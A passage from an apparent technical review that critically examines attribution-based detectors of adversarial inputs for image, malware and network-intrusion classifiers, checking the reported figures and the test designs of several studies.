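| DDN | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

For FGSM and PGD, the network given only the image did about as well as the whole ensemble. These attacks change nearly every pixel by a similar amount, and a convolutional network can probably learn to detect that texture without attributions. The attribution maps helped against the other three attacks, whose changes are harder to see.

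X-Ensemble did much worse against those three when the attacker used a substitute model. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector was trained on images optimised against the protected classifier, whereas these images were optimised against the substitute. They consider the loss tolerable because attacks through a substitute also succeed less often. It may matter more for malware, since an attacker outside a security company usually can't access its model and has to use a substitute.

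The detector's results are all AUCs, with no false alarm rate, but the whole system's accuracy on clean images indirectly shows the effect of false alarms. When X-Ensemble flags an image, it randomly alters the pixels with the largest attributions and classifies the image again, using a version of the classifier retrained for such images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the whole system was 82% accurate, compared with 86% for the unprotected classifier. On clean images from 20 ImageNet classes, it was 89% accurate, compared with 95%. These losses come from clean images that X-Ensemble flagged and then classified wrongly, so they don't count the false alarms that ended in a correct label.

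### Attacks missing from the training data

All three groups tested their detectors on attacks that were not used to make the training images. Fidel and colleagues reported the best results. They left out one combination of algorithm and distance measure at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. The AUC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, about the same as before. But the training data could still include the same algorithm with another distance measure. For example, a detector tested on PGD with a limit on Euclidean distance could have been trained on PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel.

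Yang and colleagues ran a harder test, training ML-LOO only on Carlini-Wagner images. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet at 1% false alarms:

| Attack tested | What the attack keeps small | Trained on the same attack | Trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Euclidean distance | 92% | 82% |
| DeepFool | Euclidean distance | 89% | 72% |
| JSMA | number of pixels changed | 46% | 45% |
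| PGD | largest change to a pixel | 96% | 21% |
| FGSM | largest change to a pixel | 82% | 4% |

The detector trained on Carlini-Wagner, which minimises Euclidean distance here, carried over fairly well to the two other attacks that do so. It failed on FGSM and mostly failed on PGD. Allowing 5% false alarms raised its detection rate to only 14% on FGSM and 48% on PGD. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors trained on Carlini-Wagner can detect unknown attacks, even ones that use a different distance. The AUCs of 0.796 for FGSM and 0.879 for PGD are better than guessing, but with a 14% detection rate the detector would be of little use against FGSM.

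X-Ensemble showed the same pattern more strongly. When Wang and colleagues trained it only on FGSM, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 1.00 for PGD but 0.49 for Carlini-Wagner. Training it only on DeepFool gave 0.97 for Carlini-Wagner but 0.39 for PGD, so it tended to score PGD images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones. Training on both FGSM and DeepFool gave 0.98 or more on all versions of PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DDN. The AUC was 0.83 on an attack that changes only three pixels, which is unlike either training attack.

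These detectors therefore seem to learn how one family of attacks changes the attributions, rather than a general sign of manipulation. That would also explain the good results of Fidel and colleagues, because their training data nearly always included an attack similar to the one left out. One exception is the X-Ensemble detector on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, which was trained only on DeepFool but still reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on PGD.

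Later work on image detectors treats this as a general problem. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) argues that testing against one assumed attack makes detectors look better than they are. It counts a detection as successful only if the detector recognises all the different attacks. Under that rule, the ML-LOO detector trained on Carlini-Wagner could score at most 4%, its score on FGSM. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports that small modifications to an attack still degrade existing detectors significantly, and proposes a detector that works from features of the image, without using the base classifier.

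Changing the base classifier causes a similar problem. Fidel and colleagues left testing whether a detector still works after such a change to future work. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studied detectors that read a network's internal layers and found that reusing one directly on a new network is unreliable. It got better results by training a small component that converts the new network's internal values into a form the old detector can use. With very little data from the new network, training a new detector from scratch worked about as well. Attribution signatures also depend on the base classifier. Security companies have to retrain their models as malware changes, so they would have to plan for retraining the second stage as well.

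### What does not carry over to malware and network traffic

Fidel and colleagues also left other kinds of data to future work. Security data differ from images in ways that affect the signature, the training set and the measured error rates.

Nearly all of Drebin's features are absent from any one app, and masking an absent feature with a zero changes nothing. Well over three quarters of an app's LOO attributions are therefore zero, so the 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero. The basic ML-LOO score would be 0 for every app, manipulated or not. A detector could use only the features that are present, but that is a different signature, and the image experiments don't show how well it works.

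The other two designs also rely on properties of image classifiers. X-Ensemble's convolutional networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring positions in a Drebin vector may be unrelated. Neither design works on EMBER's decision trees, which have no useful gradients and no layers. Even if the malware classifier is a neural network, one with a single output would give the detector of Fidel and colleagues 64 numbers from 64 neurons instead of 640, and the detector would lose the comparison between ten classes.

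Training data are also harder to get for malware than for images. Fidel and colleagues collected more than 54,000 successful adversarial images, and they only had to check that each one fooled the classifier. For malware, someone would also have to confirm that each modified program runs and still does its damage. Researchers can skip this check by using feature-space attacks, but then the detector may learn to recognise impossible vectors, such as a byte histogram that does not sum to one. Such a detector would score well in the test but miss real evasive files.

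The image tests also used roughly equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 files are evasive, and a detector performs as well as ML-LOO did against Carlini-Wagner on ResNet, with 86% detection at 1% false alarms. It would flag 86 evasive files and 999 others, so about 8% of its flags would be correct, compared with about 99% in the balanced test. Operators would need a much lower false alarm rate, and a test with 1,000 clean images is too small to measure a rate that low.

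Finally, malware authors can make large changes as well as small ones. In the PGD experiments with ML-LOO, no pixel moved by more than about 3% of its range, but a malware author can add three strings or three thousand, append megabytes of data, or rebuild the program around a legitimate one. ML-LOO did badly when the attack's confidence changed, even when the algorithm stayed the same, and the detectors of Zhang and colleagues did badly when trained on strong attacks and tested on weak ones. Because the range of possible changes is far wider for malware, a malware detector would have to be trained on both light and heavy modifications, and its detection rate measured separately for each.

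## Can a detector for network traffic learn from clean data alone?

A second-stage detector trained only on clean data needs neither examples of evasive inputs nor an unmodified copy of the flow it is checking. Network traffic seems to suit this approach because operators can record large amounts of ordinary traffic and the feature vectors are short. But the detector learns only from its reference data, so its results depend heavily on what its designers counted as clean.

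### An autoencoder for each class

Ko and Lim built a detector of this kind for images in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021). As far as they knew, it was the first to use explanations without any attack examples. Their base classifier was a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, and the signature was the gradient of the predicted digit's score with respect to each of the 784 pixels.

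For each of the ten digits, they trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. Theirs compressed 784 gradients into 64 numbers. To compress data this much, an autoencoder has to rely on regularities in its training data, so it usually does a poor job of rebuilding data that lacks them. The detector flags an image if the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the signature and its reconstruction, is above a threshold.

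The detector uses the autoencoder for the digit that the base classifier predicted. If an attacker alters a 7 so that the classifier labels it a 3, the detector checks whether the explanation for the altered image looks like that of a real 3.

The AUC averaged 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD when the attacks changed each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. The supervised SHAP detector of Fidel and colleagues did about as well on the same dataset, though against different attacks. An earlier detector that filters noise out of images was more accurate than Ko and Lim's on FGSM at all three strengths they compared, and slightly less accurate on PGD. These results are encouraging for clean-only training, but MNIST is an easy case because all images of a given digit look much alike.

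An intrusion detector often has only two classes, benign and malicious. The base classifier labels an evasive flow benign, so in this design the detector would compare the flow's signature with those of real benign flows.

### LIME explanations of normal records

*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI-Based Intrusion Detection Systems Using Explainable AI* (2021) proposes comparing explanations to detect adversarial network traffic. The framework first trains a support vector machine to detect intrusions and uses LIME to explain the records labelled normal. It then uses those explanations to analyse the classifier's new decisions. If an attacker alters a malicious record until the classifier labels it normal, its explanation may still differ from those of truly normal records.

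LIME is a weak basis for such a reference because, as Kalakoti and colleagues found, its attributions vary so much between similar inputs. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) found that the way LIME generates variants of an input also makes its attributions vary. They tested three classifiers on each of four traffic datasets. In six of the twelve combinations, standard LIME picked exactly the same top features every time they repeated the explanation.

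They then changed the sampling so that the variants followed rules for valid traffic. In those six cases, the average overlap between repeated runs (the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either) fell from 1 to 0.575. The perfect repeatability therefore came from the sampling method, so anyone who builds a LIME reference has to keep the sampling fixed, just as they would keep the background set fixed for SHAP.

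El-Mahmoud and colleagues also replaced the top-ranked features with average values and measured how well the attributions matched the changes in the score. For the neural network, the correlation averaged 0.63 for SHAP, 0.28 for LIME and −0.07 for LIME with the new sampling. A detector can work with attributions that describe the model poorly, as long as clean and evasive flows get consistently different ones. But random variation widens the range of attributions for clean flows, so an evasive flow is more likely to fall inside it.

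### A normal range for each attribution

A simpler detector records the usual range of each feature's attribution and flags inputs whose attributions fall outside it. *Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Güvenç Paltun, Fuladi and El Malki, 2025) describes this method, which is meant to work with only a few features. An earlier explanation-based detector from the same Ericsson researchers, presented in *Introspective Intrusion Detection System Through Explainable AI* (2024), needed a large number of features.

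They first compute SHAP values for every training input. For each feature j, they take the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of those values. A new input x counts as normal only if every one of its SHAP values Sⱼ(x) satisfies

μⱼ − λσⱼ ≤ Sⱼ(x) ≤ μⱼ + λσⱼ

The detector flags an input if even one SHAP value falls outside its range. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues assume that each feature's SHAP values are normally distributed and suggest λ = 2, which covers about 95% of them.

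The 95% applies to each feature separately, and the chance that at least one falls outside its range grows with the number of features. If the SHAP values were independent, the rule would flag about 21% of inputs from the same distribution as the training data with five features, and about 84% with 39. SHAP values are usually correlated, so the real figures would be lower, but λ still has to rise with the number of features. For 39 independent features, keeping false alarms to 1% would require a λ of about 3.7.

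The assumption of a normal distribution causes a further problem for features that are either 0 or 1, such as a flag for a network protocol. Suppose that a share p of training flows use a protocol, and the base classifier is linear with weight w on its flag. With the training data as the background set, a flow that uses the protocol gets an attribution of w(1 − p), and one that does not gets −wp. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is |w|√(p(1 − p)), so a flow that uses the protocol lies

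√((1 − p)/p)

standard deviations from the mean, whatever the weight. This is more than 2 whenever p is below 20%. With λ = 2, the rule therefore flags every flow that uses a protocol found in less than a fifth of the training flows. With λ = 3, the limit is 10%.

In their experiment, Güvenç Paltun and colleagues used a different rule. They estimated the distribution of the SHAP values with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth curve on each training value and averages the curves:

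p(s) = (1/nh) × Σᵢ K((s − sᵢ)/h)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the training values, K is the shape of the curve and h is its width. This estimate can have several peaks, so it suits flags better than a mean and standard deviation. The researchers then measured each new input's distance from normal behaviour and compared it with a threshold set as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean.

The paper does not give the distance measure, the curve width or the threshold. It is also unclear whether the method estimates one distribution per feature or a joint one for all five. Other researchers therefore could not reproduce the tested rule exactly, and the results do not show how well the rule as written works.

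### Five features of a mobile network

Güvenç Paltun and colleagues tested the detector on signalling storms. A phone has to exchange several control messages with a base station before it can send data, and the base station reserves resources while it waits for the phone to finish. In a signalling storm, a malicious device starts many connections and never completes them. The test base station could hold up to 16 reservations at once, each for about 2.7 seconds. The attacking device sent about 132 messages per second, which blocked the base station in about 157 milliseconds.

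The five features describe this exchange of messages. One of them falls when devices send fewer of the messages that complete a connection. The base classifier was itself an autoencoder trained on the features of normal traffic, and it labeled inputs with a large reconstruction error as attacks. An attacker then used the Basic Iterative Method to alter the malicious inputs until the classifier labeled them normal.

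The results with and without a second stage are below. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the inputs and measures how much worse the model performs.

| Second stage | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7619 | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.8095 | 0.6364 | 0.4667 |
| LIME | 0.8307 | 0.6383 | 0.6667 |
| SHAP | 0.9259 | 0.7627 | 1.0000 |

Without a second stage, the base classifier missed every attack but was still 76% accurate, because about three quarters of the inputs were normal. SHAP found all the attacks and had the highest precision, so its better recall did not simply come from flagging more inputs at random.

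The sample was probably small, since all the figures fit a test of 189 inputs, 45 of them attacks, in which SHAP detected all 45 and raised 14 false alarms. A detector that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one in sixteen chance of finding all 45 in such a test. SHAP's advantage over permutation importance is also hard to interpret. Permutation importance normally gives one number per feature for a whole dataset, not for one input, and Güvenç Paltun and colleagues do not explain how they adapted it.

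A more serious limitation is that the experiment had one malicious device and no benign one, so it did not test a crowd of legitimate phones. A base station under heavy legitimate load also receives fewer completion messages, because it cannot answer every phone. Güvenç Paltun and colleagues chose their features partly to distinguish this situation from an attack, since the two need different responses, but they do not say which devices produced the normal traffic. A legitimate but unusual event, such as a busy stadium, could push SHAP values outside their normal range.

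False alarms matter more because the system automatically relabels inputs from normal to malicious when they fall outside the normal distribution. An operator that then blocks the devices involved would disconnect legitimate users at the busiest time.

Güvenç Paltun and colleagues also present the method as a way to identify the features an attacker changed. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well attributions do this on their own datasets. Standard LIME ranked a perturbed feature highest in only 6% of cases, and LIME with the new sampling did so in 15%. A detector can still pick up a change in the signature as a whole, but an analyst cannot assume that the feature with the largest attribution is the one the attacker altered.

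### An autoencoder for SHAP signatures

Checking each feature's attribution against its own range cannot detect unusual combinations. In ordinary traffic, for example, the attributions for packet count and byte count might rise and fall together. A flow with a high attribution for one and a low one for the other could pass both range checks, even if no clean flow has that combination. An autoencoder can learn that the two attributions move together.

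Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, built such a detector for the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes cameras, sensors and smart appliances. They used part of CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic, including 33 kinds of attack, from a test network of 105 real devices. They merged all the attacks into one malicious class and trained a neural network to separate it from benign traffic.

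For each flow, DeepExplainer computed one SHAP value for each of the 39 features, with a background set drawn from the clean training data.

The autoencoder turns a SHAP signature z into a reconstruction ẑ. The detector flags the flow if

‖z − ẑ‖² > 0.02

The left side adds up the squared errors of all 39 values. The sum exceeds the threshold if one value is wrong by 0.15, or if all 39 are each wrong by 0.023. The detector can therefore respond to a large change in one attribution or to small changes in many.

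Sharma and colleagues created adversarial flows with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, using full knowledge of the base classifier. They tested the detector on 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 adversarial flows for each attack, and compared it with a model they describe as adversarially trained.

| Detector | False alarms | FGSM missed | PGD missed | DeepFool missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP autoencoder | 45 | 52 | 0 | 96 |
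| Comparison model | 265 | 1,023 | 790 | 3,351 |

The SHAP autoencoder detected at least 99% of the flows from every attack, with a false alarm rate below 0.5%. Most image detectors did much worse, even those trained on the attacks used to test them.

Sharma and colleagues do not report how large the changes to the flows were or how often the adversarial flows fooled the base classifier. The size matters because small changes are usually harder to detect, as Yang and colleagues found when they varied the attacker's confidence. The "attack success rate" that Sharma and colleagues list is the share of adversarial flows that the second-stage detector missed, so it repeats the counts in the table above.

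The false alarm count does not quite match the threshold either. Sharma and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation flows, so about 100 of the 10,000 clean test flows should have exceeded it, but only 45 did. They may have rounded the threshold up to 0.02, or the test flows may have been easier to reconstruct than the validation flows.

The comparison model does not help much in judging the result, because its description is contradictory. Sharma and colleagues write that they trained it on adversarial examples from FGSM, but also that both models are autoencoders trained only on clean data. Neither description matches what adversarial training normally means, which is adding attacked inputs with their correct labels to the base classifier's training data. If the comparison model was an autoencoder trained on clean flow features, its results would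 show how much the SHAP values improved detection. If its training data included FGSM flows, it may have learned to reconstruct the inputs it was supposed to flag.

### Clean attacks or clean traffic?

In this experiment, "clean" seems to mean an attack that nobody has perturbed, whereas clean data in such a study would usually include benign traffic. The equation that defines the autoencoder's input selects only flows with the malicious label, and Sharma and colleagues also write that the signatures come from malicious samples. The clean test flows were probably attacks too, although they do not say so explicitly.

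The SHAP autoencoder compares an evasive flow with malicious flows, its true class, whereas Ko and Lim's detector would compare it with benign flows, the class that the base classifier assigned to it. The difference matters because SHAP values add up to the score minus the background average, and a successful evasion has to change the score.

In an illustrative example, the average score over the background set is 0.60, and the base classifier labels a flow malicious if it scores above 0.50.

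| Flow | Score | Sum of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, unperturbed | 0.98 | +0.38 |
| Attack, after a strong perturbation | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Attack, just past the decision boundary | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| Ordinary benign flow | 0.05 | −0.55 |

An autoencoder trained on signatures that add up to about +0.38 will probably do a poor job of reconstructing one that adds up to −0.50. The large reconstruction error would expose the evasive flow, but the benign flow's sum is just as far from +0.38. The detector could therefore do very well on attack flows and still flag most benign traffic.

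On a test that contains only attack flows, even a rule that ignores attributions and flags every flow the base classifier labels benign would do well. It would catch every successful evasion, and its only false alarms would be unperturbed attacks that the base classifier had missed. On a real network it would be useless, because it would flag nearly all legitimate traffic.

The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, so it changes the sum of the SHAP values less than a strong attack does, and the detector missed DeepFool flows most often. PGD can push a flow much further past that point, and the detector missed no PGD flows. However, DeepFool also makes smaller changes to the features, which could make its flows harder to detect for other reasons.

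The equation selects flows by their true label, but it may contain an error. SHAP software can return separate attributions for each class, and Sharma and colleagues may have used the attributions for the malicious class, computed for all flows. The autoencoder would then have been trained on benign signatures as well, and 45 false alarms in 10,000 clean flows would be a more useful result.

Running the trained autoencoder on benign flows alone would answer the question. Operators could not avoid the problem by using the detector only on flows that the base classifier labels malicious, because an evasive flow is by definition one that it labels benign. The detector has to examine the flows that the classifier labels benign, most of which are legitimate.

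### Protocol flags with impossible values

Many of the 39 features in CIC-IoT2023 indicate which protocols a flow uses, including Telnet for remote logins, IRC for chat and IGMP for managing groups of receivers. Others describe packet sizes and the gaps between packets. An attacker who controls a device can add delays between packets, but cannot make the value of the Telnet feature negative.

FGSM does not enforce such limits. If its step is 0.1, a Telnet flag of 0 becomes 0.1 or −0.1. Sharma and colleagues do not mention limiting features to their possible range or keeping the flags consistent with each other after the attack. Their attributions suggest that invalid values may have affected the result. The table shows some of their SHAP values, apparently scaled so that the most important feature is always 1.

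| Feature | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between packets | 0.0011 | 0.4972 | 0.2682 |
| Total size | 0.0266 | 0.3996 | 0.1896 |
| Telnet | 0.0002 | 0.0188 | 0.1774 |
| IRC | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.0719 |
| IGMP | 0.0002 | 0.0500 | 0.0748 |

The last three features barely mattered for clean flows, but their importance rose by a factor of about 90 to 900 under attack. Invalid values would produce this pattern. If almost no flow uses Telnet, the Telnet flag is nearly always equal to its background average, so its SHAP value is close to zero even if the network gives it a large weight. When an attack moves the flag away from zero, that large weight affects the signature. The detector may partly be recognising flows that could not exist, and checking the flags directly would catch some of those without SHAP.

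This doesn't explain the largest increase under FGSM, which was for the gap between packets, a feature an attacker can actually change. That gap rose from 33rd to second in the feature ranking, and total size rose from 20th to third. A detector could still use changes like these if every flag had a valid value.

The published values also probably contain an error. The DeepFool and FGSM values are identical for all 39 features, to every decimal place given. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two attacks change a flow in different ways. The mistake may affect only the analysis of feature importance, since the detection results differ, with 96 misses for DeepFool and 52 for FGSM. Either way, the table gives no reliable information about how DeepFool changes the attributions.

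Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the feature "Number" is robust because it ranks first for clean flows and under every attack. However, a feature can keep its rank even if its SHAP value changes. The published value for "Number" is 1 in every column, but if they scaled each column by its largest value, the top feature would always have a value of 1, whatever its original SHAP value.

### What happens when the flows obey the rules

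El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much attacks depend on invalid values, using a neural network and four other traffic datasets. They wrote rules that every flow has to satisfy:

- Durations and packet counts cannot be negative.
- A flow's protocol must be one of the permitted types, with a 1 for that type and 0 for the others.
- The longest packet must be at least as long as the average one, and the average at least as long as the shortest.
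- Flags that exist only in TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, must be zero in other flows.
- A feature calculated from other features must match them.

They ran FGSM and PGD without restrictions, then corrected every value that broke a rule and gave the corrected flow to the base classifier. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.1 on each change, the corrections reduced the success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% for FGSM and from 74.6% to 58.8% for PGD. The corrections stopped about a fifth of the successful attacks. Most still worked, so invalid values are not the main reason intrusion detectors are vulnerable to these attacks.

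Even the corrected flows may not be possible in practice. They follow the rules, but no one checked whether a real sequence of packets could produce all their feature values together. The success rates could also be too low, since an attacker who searched only among valid flows might find better changes than those that remain after correction. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

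The same experiment offers some support for detection from attributions. For each attribution method, it compared the attribution vectors before and after FGSM and the corrections, using cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). The most stable method, a version of DeepLIFT, had an average similarity of only about 0.45 over the range of attack strengths, so the attributions changed a lot even when the flows obeyed the rules.

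DeepExplainer is based on DeepLIFT, so this is relevant to the SHAP autoencoder. But a clean-only detector has no access to the original flow, so it can detect an evasive flow only if the new signature differs from those of all ordinary flows. A large change from the original doesn't guarantee this, because two unrelated benign flows can also have very different signatures. No study here trained a clean-only detector on benign traffic and then tested it on evasive flows with valid values.

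### Unfamiliar traffic that nobody manipulated

A clean-only detector measures how far a signature is from its reference data, and an attacker is only one possible reason for a large distance. *Robust Network Intrusion Detection through Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barnard, Marchetti and DaSilva, 2022) uses almost the same design to distinguish new kinds of attack from those like the attacks in the training data. Its base classifier is a set of boosted decision trees trained on NSL-KDD, a common benchmark for intrusion detection, and its autoencoder is trained on SHAP explanations of the classifier's decisions. The paper reports that the autoencoder detects new attacks accurately.

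Nobody had altered those new attacks to fool the base classifier. Operators usually want to know about new attacks, so these false alarms do little harm. But the detector could also flag a new camera model, a software update that changes how often a device contacts its server, or a protocol new to the network. The operator can't tell which of these has happened from the distance to the reference data. If a study draws its clean test flows from the same recordings as its training flows, the test will rarely include such changes, and the measured false alarm rate will be lower than it would be on a live network.

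Operators can update the reference data as the network changes without collecting new attack examples, but they need to know that the new data are clean. If they collect whatever the base classifier labels benign, they will include any evasive flows it has misclassified, and the detector may learn to treat those as normal. Recording traffic in an isolated test network, as in CIC-IoT2023, reduces that risk but leaves out much of the variety of a live network.

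## What if the detector needs the unmodified original for comparison?

A detector trained only on clean data has to judge one signature against the whole variety of ordinary traffic. Some researchers avoid this by explaining the same flow before and after an attack modifies it and measuring how far the attributions moved, which they call explanation drift. Drift is easy to measure in a laboratory, where the researchers modified the flow themselves and still have the original.

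### Drift and top-k overlap

Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, combine two measures. Drift is the mean absolute difference between the attributions of an input x and those of its perturbed copy x′, both computed for the same class:

D = (1/F) × Σⱼ |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|

Here F is the number of features. Top-k overlap takes the k features with the largest absolute attributions in each explanation, Sₖ(x) and Sₖ(x′), and gives the share that appears in both lists:

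Oₖ = |Sₖ(x) ∩ Sₖ(x′)| / k

An illustrative flow with four features shows how they work.

| Feature | Original | Perturbed copy | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Bytes sent | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gap between packets | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| Destination port | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.03 |

The differences add up to 0.75, so the drift is about 0.19. The top two features changed from duration and bytes sent to packet gap and bytes sent, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5.

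Drift partly duplicates the information in the score. SHAP values add up to the score minus a constant, so if an attack lowers the score by 0.75, the absolute changes in the SHAP values must total at least 0.75. But SHAP values can also change without affecting the score, because increases in some can cancel decreases in others.

Top-k overlap comes from research on explanation methods. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists it, along with rank correlations, among the usual measures of how sensitive a method is to changes in the input. Some of the measured change can be noise, so even an exact copy of a flow can show some drift. In an experiment in *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), KernelSHAP explained one unchanged record 20 times with a budget of 200 samples. Only 74% of the features selected in at least one run appeared in every run.

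### A drift detector for windows of traffic

Maseno and colleagues used TON_IoT, a dataset with normal traffic and nine kinds of attack. Their base classifiers were a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a gated recurrent unit network (GRU). Both are recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward. Each input was a window of five consecutive flows, labeled with the class of the last flow.

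Both models classified about 96% of the clean test windows correctly. That figure is probably too high. Neighbouring windows share four of their five flows, and Maseno and colleagues split the windows at random, so most test windows had near-copies in the training set.

The main attack, FGSM with a step of 0.1 on the standardised features, reduced accuracy to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU. It changed only feature vectors, and the paper does not mention keeping categories such as the protocol valid. Iterative PGD with the same limit reduced accuracy further, to 33% and 35%, but the drift results appear to cover only FGSM.

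Maseno and colleagues report "evasion rates" of 37% for the LSTM and 47% for the GRU, but these count every changed prediction, so they overstate how often malicious traffic passed as normal. The rates include normal flows relabelled as attacks and one kind of attack mistaken for another. Under adversarial attack, the GRU mislabelled 29% of normal windows according to the paper's table, or 21% according to its text.

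The simpler of the two detectors was a rule that flags a pair if its drift is above one threshold or its top-k overlap is below another. The other was a logistic regression on six statistics of the pair:

- mean drift
- the spread of the drift across features
- the largest single change
- the Euclidean size of the change
- top-k overlap
- the proportion of attributions that changed a lot

KernelSHAP was too slow for a large test, so Maseno and colleagues used it on only 100 pairs. Each explanation used 50 background samples and 100 sampled maskings, which is less than a twentieth of the SHAP library's default number of maskings. They then tested 2,000 pairs with GradientExplainer, a faster method that estimates SHAP values from gradients.

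| Detector | Pairs | LSTM AUC | GRU AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.815 | 0.752 |
| Logistic regression, KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| Rule, GradientExplainer | 2,000 | 0.705 | 0.732 |

The logistic regression looks better than the rule, but the paper does not describe a separate test set for it, and six coefficients can fit 100 examples quite closely. The paper also gives no results for the logistic regression on the larger sample. The rule did worse on that sample than on the 100 pairs, especially for the LSTM. The attribution method changed along with the sample, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. Maseno and colleagues treat the small test as exploratory and recommend drift only as an additional signal for analysts.

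On the larger sample, the rule had a recall of 0.72 for the LSTM and 0.71 for the GRU, and a specificity (the share of negatives it correctly did not flag) of 0.85 and 0.86. A yes-or-no rule with those rates has an AUC of about 0.78, the average of its recall and specificity, so the reported AUCs of 0.705 and 0.732 are surprisingly low. They may describe the drift score without the overlap.

The small sample suggests another reason. Its "adversarial" pairs clustered at medium drift, while its "normal" pairs ranged both lower and higher. If drift is distributed the same way in the larger sample, raising the drift threshold to reduce false alarms would leave mostly "normal" pairs flagged.

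### Which pairs counted as normal

In the 100-pair test, a pair was "adversarial" if the prediction changed between the original and the perturbed copy, and "normal" if it did not. Every pair contained a perturbed input, so the "normal" class included no untouched traffic.

Maseno and colleagues do not state the labelling rule for the 2,000 pairs, but it can be inferred from their results. Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, weighted by the numbers of positives and negatives, so the three published rates determine how many positives there were. The counts below also reproduce the published precision.

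| Model | Positives flagged | Positives missed | Negatives flagged | Negatives not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 532 | 206 | 195 | 1,067 |
| GRU | 675 | 270 | 147 | 908 |

The larger test almost certainly used the same labels as the smaller one. The LSTM had 738 positives (36.9% of the pairs) and the GRU had 945 (47.3%), close to the 37.4% and 47.0% of predictions that changed under FGSM. If half the sample had been untouched and half perturbed, both models would have had 1,000 positives.

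The specificity of about 0.85 means that the detector wrongly flagged about 15% of the negatives, which were all inputs that an attack had altered without changing the prediction. The experiment did not measure how often the detector flags unmodified legitimate traffic.

The detector also estimates something the operator could check directly. Computing drift requires both the original and the perturbed copy, and anyone who has both can run the base classifier on each and see whether the predictions differ. Maseno and colleagues defined the labels in exactly this way, so the check would always be right, even without SHAP values. The drift rule missed more than a quarter of the changed predictions.

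### No original to compare with

On a live network, the detector receives only one version of each flow. If an attacker has modified the flow, only the attacker has the original; otherwise, no second version exists. The detector therefore cannot compute the inputs to either the rule or the logistic regression.

If the original were available, finding the manipulation would be easy. *Detecting Adversarial Manipulation in Intrusion Detection Systems through Explainable AI Attribution Drift*, a student project by Khidr, kept only attacks that left the predicted label unchanged, so comparing predictions would not have revealed them. For each combination of dataset, attack and attribution method, Khidr compared 500 originals with their perturbed copies, using clean-to-clean comparisons as the negative class. The AUC was between 0.998 and 1.

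The attributions had hardly changed, with a mean cosine distance of at most 0.0004, where 0 means that the vectors point the same way. This small drift was enough for detection because the clean comparisons showed almost none. With a deterministic attribution method, an unmodified flow compared with itself has a drift of exactly zero, so any positive value reveals a change, but so would comparing the feature values directly.

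Paired drift is still useful for studying a model in the laboratory. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) average each feature's drift over many inputs to find the features whose attributions are least stable under attack, but they do not present drift as a detector.

### How far explanations move under DeepFool

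Any threshold on drift or overlap also depends on the dataset and the attribution method. In *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, Munilla and Khammas (2026) computed attributions for 100 flows from each of three datasets before and after a DeepFool attack and measured the overlap between the top ten features. The last column shows the expected overlap between two random lists of ten features, which is ten divided by the number of features.

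| Dataset | Features | SHAP overlap | LIME overlap | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

An overlap of 0.45 therefore means different things on different datasets. On N-BaIoT, the two explanations would have much in common. On BoT-IoT, 0.45 is slightly less than chance, so the features SHAP ranked as important after the attack tended to be ones that had mattered little before. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the average SHAP pair on both datasets but not on Edge-IIoT.

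The high overlap on Edge-IIoT may partly reflect failed attacks, since Munilla and Khammas note that few predictions changed there. The LIME results for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT are identical, including the confidence intervals (0.821 to 0.881), so one may be a copying error.

LIME's top features changed less than SHAP's on all three datasets. This helps an analyst who wants a steady explanation, but it gives a drift detector a smaller change to detect. It also doesn't show that LIME described the models better. When Munilla and Khammas added a meaningless feature to the training data, it was prominent in LIME's post-attack explanations for every dataset, while SHAP's were less affected.

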